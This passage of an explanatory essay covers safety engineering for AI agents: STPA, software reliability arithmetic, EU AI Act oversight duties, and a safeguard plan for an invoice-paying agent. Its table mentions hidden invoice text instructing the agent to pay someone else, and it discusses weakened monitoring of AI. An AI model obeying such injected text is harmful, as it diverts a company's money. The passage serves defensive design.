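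The shared cause can also be a management decision. Carlucci and colleagues describe how an AI company's safeguards could weaken together over several months. Staff grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review more code with the same number of people. Each change looks reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressure to work faster. A reviewer can lose independence even without this pressure. If the agent explains its code, the reviewer may check whether the code fits the explanation instead of whether it is safe.

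### Leveson's objection

Leveson and colleagues have a more basic objection to methods that multiply the failure rates of parts: an accident can happen when no part has failed. In 1999 NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed while landing. When its legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced brief false signals, as engineers expected. The software treated these signals as proof that the craft had landed and shut down the engines. The legs, software and engines all met their specifications, but nobody had considered how the legs and the software would interact.

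Reliability and safety are different properties. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning its neighbours. Leveson and colleagues mention that reactors of the Chernobyl design had a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures. They argue that spare parts protect against random breakdowns, such as a worn-out valve, but do little against design errors. Most software accidents come from design errors, because software doesn't wear out.

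Control, a trade magazine, reports Leveson's advice to treat safety as a problem of control instead of failure. Her method for doing this is systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. It puts people and software in the same diagram, as controllers that give commands and receive feedback, and has four main steps:

1. Decide which losses are unacceptable and which states of the system could lead to them.
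2. Draw the controllers, the commands each can give and the feedback each receives.
3. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to omit it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out what could lead a controller to do this, and change the design to prevent it.

For the Mars lander, one command would be "shut down the engines", which is dangerous before touchdown. In the fourth step, engineers would ask what could make the software register a landing too early, and the leg sensors would be an obvious candidate. That is easy to see in hindsight, but the method at least prompts engineers to ask the question, which estimating how often each sensor breaks would not do.

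The method also helps a designer place safeguards because it covers the information each controller has. A diagram of Knight's router would have had an arrow for outgoing orders but no return arrow for a comparison with customers' orders. An analyst could have noticed that the return arrow was absent without predicting that a technician would miss a server.

Researchers have recently tried STPA on AI. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to a published safety argument for controlling an AI system and found that it could identify causes that less structured methods might miss. Carlucci and colleagues used it to find the late shutdown. They found the drift and the review problem with a related method, which examines how ordinary variations in daily work can combine to cause harm. They explain that multiplying probabilities doesn't yet work for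 loss of control over AI, because there is no accepted way to divide such an event into steps and no catastrophic case from which to estimate a rate.

But STPA produces a long list of dangers without showing which matter most. Carlucci and colleagues left theirs unranked because they had only public documents and could not confirm that any of the dangers occurred in practice. They also acknowledge that other analysts might produce a different list. A designer who has found 40 dangers but can add only three safeguards still needs some idea of how likely each danger is.

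### What defenders of the numbers reply

In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000), the computer scientist Bev Littlewood answered the argument that probabilities don't apply to design errors. A program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time, so in that sense the failure isn't random. But nobody knows when that input will next occur. To the user, the failures are as unpredictable as those of a worn-out valve, so it makes sense to ask how often they will happen.

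Engineers can also measure this, up to a point. To be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, they need about 4,600 realistic tests without a failure. For the limit in the trading example, at one failure in 100 demands, they need about 460. A firm that has one bad release a year can't wait for 460 bad releases, but it can simulate them.

Littlewood agrees that separately written programs often fail together, as the earlier voting experiments found, and proposes a way round the problem for a complex safety system with a simple backup. Engineers estimate how often the complex system fails, and separately how likely it is that the backup contains any fault at all. They then assume the worst, that a faulty backup always fails when the complex system does. If the complex system fails one time in 10,000 and there is a one in 100 chance that the backup is faulty, both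 fail at most

0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one time in a million. This still assumes that the two estimates are independent, but that is easier to believe than that two complex programs will fail on different inputs. It also favours a guard short enough for engineers to prove that it has no faults.

This answers part of Leveson's objection. Littlewood concedes that a proof cannot guarantee safety if the specification is wrong, and the lander's software met its specification. He also warns that test results don't carry over to a different environment. That warning matters more when someone is attacking the system. A fraudster who finds the one request in 100 that gets past a limit will send only that request, so the limit will fail every time.

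Even specialists in layers of protection analysis limit its use. Chambers considers it poorly suited to complex systems, and Bridges, Dowell and Massello note in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (Beyond Administrative Controls)* (2026) that it may be difficult to apply where human error dominates. It seems sensible to use Leveson's method first to find missing feedback and wrong rules, and then to use layers of protection analysis to compare safeguards against the remaining dangers. Its numbers are most trustworthy for simple guards that engineers can test hundreds of times, and least trustworthy for the judgement of an AI agent.

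### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system both to make the system reliable and to design it for human supervision. Article 15 requires the system to be accurate, robust and secure, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to make it robust. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to override or stop it and staying aware of their tendency to trust it too much.

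An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing creditworthiness, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. An agent that only pays a company's suppliers would probably fall outside both groups. Neither article specifies how quickly a person must be able to intervene, so even where the Act applies, the designer has to compare the time available with the time people need.

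### An agent that makes payments

A company might use an AI agent to read suppliers' invoices and pay them by bank transfer, making 200 payments a day that average $5,000 each. If a fault made the agent send one payment a second, it would pay out a normal day's $1 million in three minutes and 20 seconds. The company could divide its safeguards as follows.

| Danger | Built-in safeguard | People and procedures | Main reasons |
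|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the same invoice repeatedly | A guard blocks second payments and freezes the account after 30 payments in ten minutes | A clerk finds the cause before payments restart | Only seconds to act; exact rule |
| The agent pays more than the company owes | The guard compares each payment with order and delivery records that the agent cannot edit | A clerk resolves any mismatch | Exact rule; arises daily |
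| A fraudster sends new bank details for a real supplier | The guard holds payments to any changed account | A clerk phones the supplier on the number already on file | Software can detect the change but not explain it; transfers are hard to reverse |
| A fake supplier sends a plausible invoice | The agent can pay only suppliers on an approved list | A manager outside the buying team approves each new supplier | No exact rule; only a few cases a week |
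| Hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to pay somebody else | The approved list, which the agent cannot change | Staff report strange invoices to the agent's developers | The agent might obey the text |
| Records are missing or contradict one another | The guard pauses payments | Staff make urgent payments by hand | A short delay is cheap for most bills |
| Something nobody has thought of | The account holds only one day's money | Each morning a clerk compares the bank's statement with the company's orders | No rule is possible, so the company limits the damage |

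This arrangement uses people sparingly. If a clerk had to approve all 200 payments at three minutes each, the work would take ten hours a day, and the clerk would soon approve payments without reading them. If the guard sends the clerk only eight doubtful cases a day and each takes 15 minutes, the work takes two hours.

The row on changed bank details also contains a trap for anyone who calculates the risk. Suppose fraudsters try this four times a year, the guard fails to notice one change in 100, and a clerk is fooled one time in ten. It is tempting to multiply these figures and expect 4 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.004 frauds a year. But the clerk phones the supplier only if the guard has held the payment. The fraud succeeds if either of them fails, so the company should expect

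4 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.44

frauds a year, or one every two years and three months or so. The guard and the clerk form a single layer, in which one detects the change and the other decides what to do.

A better guard would hardly help, because most of the successful frauds get past the clerk. A second check by the bank would help much more. If the bank separately compares the account holder's name with the supplier's, and misses one in ten of the remaining frauds, the company can expect about one fraud in 23 years. The clerk must also call the phone number on file, because the number in a fraudulent letter would reach the fraudster, who would confirm the new bank details.

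The one-in-ten figure for the clerk is only an assumption, borrowed from the figure for people who respond to alarms in chemical plants. The company can test it by having an auditor send fake requests to change bank details. If the clerks catch 29 in a row, the company can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten, at least for fraud attempts as convincing as the auditor's.

The company also has to decide who can change the safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' published safety rules named somebody who could widen the use of a model but nobody who could narrow it. The company should let any employee or the agent freeze payments, since a few hours' delay does little harm. Restarting payments or raising a limit should take two people, neither from the team that wants the payment made. Every exception should have an end date, so that a limit raised for one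 busy week does not stay raised for years.
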